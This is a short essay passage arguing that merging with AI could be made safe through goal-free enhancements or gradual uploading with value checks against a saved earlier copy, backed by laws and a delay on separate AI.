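The AI has to be safe before the merger only if people merge with a separate AI that has its own goals. They could instead add parts without goals, such as more memory, faster neurons or a better sense of number. They could also upload a person gradually, as Chalmers proposes, and then enlarge her mind in small steps. Either way, the enhanced mind would start with the person's own goals.

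She would need to take the steps slowly. After each one, someone who knew her well, or a saved copy of her earlier self, could check whether she still cared about the same things. The copy would judge this better than she could, because its values would not have changed with hers. If the copy could no longer follow her reasons, that would be a good time to stop.

This kind of merger would still leave people competing with one another, so it would need laws to limit copying, protect people who kept human habits that put them at a disadvantage, and stop merged people from taking the property of those who had not merged. Merging also depends on a detailed understanding of the brain, so governments would have to hold back separate AI until researchers had that understanding.

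Governments that could do all this would already have removed much of the danger that led Musk and Altman to recommend merger.
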